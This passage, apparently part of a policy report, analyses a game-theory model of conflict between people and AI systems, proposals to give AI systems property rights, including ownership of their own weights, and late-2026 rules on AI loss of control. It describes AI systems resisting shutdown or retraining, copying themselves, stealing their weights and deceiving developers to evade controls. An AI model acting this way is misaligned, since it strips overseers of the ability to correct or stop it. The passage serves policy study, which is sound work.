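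Their model has two players, people and an AI system powerful enough to have some chance of winning a conflict. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes switching the system off or retraining it.

| | AI system attacks | AI system leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | Each side gets 1,000 | People get 5,000, the AI system 0 |
| **People leave it alone** | People get 0, the AI system 5,000 | Each side gets 3,000 |

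Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. A right not to be switched off would probably not solve this, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let such systems own property, make contracts and sue. People could then trade with them, for example by offering computing power in return for a cure for a disease. If continued trade raised each side's payoff from peace to 6,000, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner for 5,000. But a side that expected to be attacked would still do better to attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

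One objection is that an AI system could use its property to become powerful enough to win a conflict with humans. Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, conflict is almost certain without rights, so granting rights would at worst delay it. This reply depends on the model being correct. If developers can train a system to accept being switched off, or can reliably contain it, then conflict is not almost certain without rights, and granting the system property might increase the danger.

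*The case for AI property rights*, an essay by Guive Assadi, argues that if AI systems could keep their wages, a developer would have a strong reason to train systems that shared its aims, because it would recover its costs only from systems that chose to repay it. Assadi says the argument fails if one system rapidly outgrows everyone else, since that system would no longer need a working economy. A developer might also decide that a system free to keep its wages was not worth building.

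*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI system should own its weights and the computing power it needs. A developer could then hardly object if the system copied those weights, and would have less to gain by stopping it. Other proposals leave humans with more control. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) combines rights with a fair procedure for restricting dangerous systems. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that people can take an AI system offline temporarily without permanently harming it, so safety measures may not conflict with its rights.

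### Rules in force and proposed in late 2026

A rule can strengthen a vendor's commercial motive to restrict its AI by making harm more expensive while leaving the vendor to decide what to do. A rule that makes the decision for the vendor, for example by forbidding a release, replaces that motive. Of the four rules below, California's and China's only strengthen the motive, while the EU code and the American draft also make some decisions for the vendor.

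| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Effect on the vendor's motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding | Loss of control, including models that copy themselves or steal their own weights | Adds to it through fines; partly replaces it by requiring safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Models that evade their developer's or user's control | Adds a little, through publicity and small fines |
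| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | AI systems that obtain resources or copy themselves | Adds a little at most, since guidance carries no penalty of its own |
| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Models' unintended actions, and how fast abilities grow | Would do both |

The EU's AI Act lists self-copying among the risks that its rules for the most capable models should address. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they meet those rules. Developers who follow it protect a model's weights against insiders, including the model itself. A developer concerned only about human thieves might otherwise leave out protection against the model.

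The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $300 million. In the externality example, the $100 million measure cost the developer $80 million more than it saved. If the rules required that measure, a 27 percent chance of the maximum fine for skipping it would make it worth buying.

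California's law is much weaker in this respect. It caps penalties at $1 million and, unlike a bill that the governor vetoed a year earlier, does not focus on liability (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). A fine of that size would not persuade the developer to spend another $80 million. The law does require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Its definition of a critical safety incident also includes a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls in a way that materially raises those risks. A developer could lose more money from customers leaving over such disclosures than from fines.

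The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Tech Policy Press reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision. A revised EU law on defective products treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, so it may not cover an agent framework that volunteers give away.

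The American draft, the SAFE AI Act, would go furthest. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If that covered an agent that copied itself onto strangers' machines, the developer would bear the strangers' losses. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models and limit how fast abilities grow. Those powers would apply even when a developer was willing to pay for the damage. The draft had one Republican backer in early December, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.
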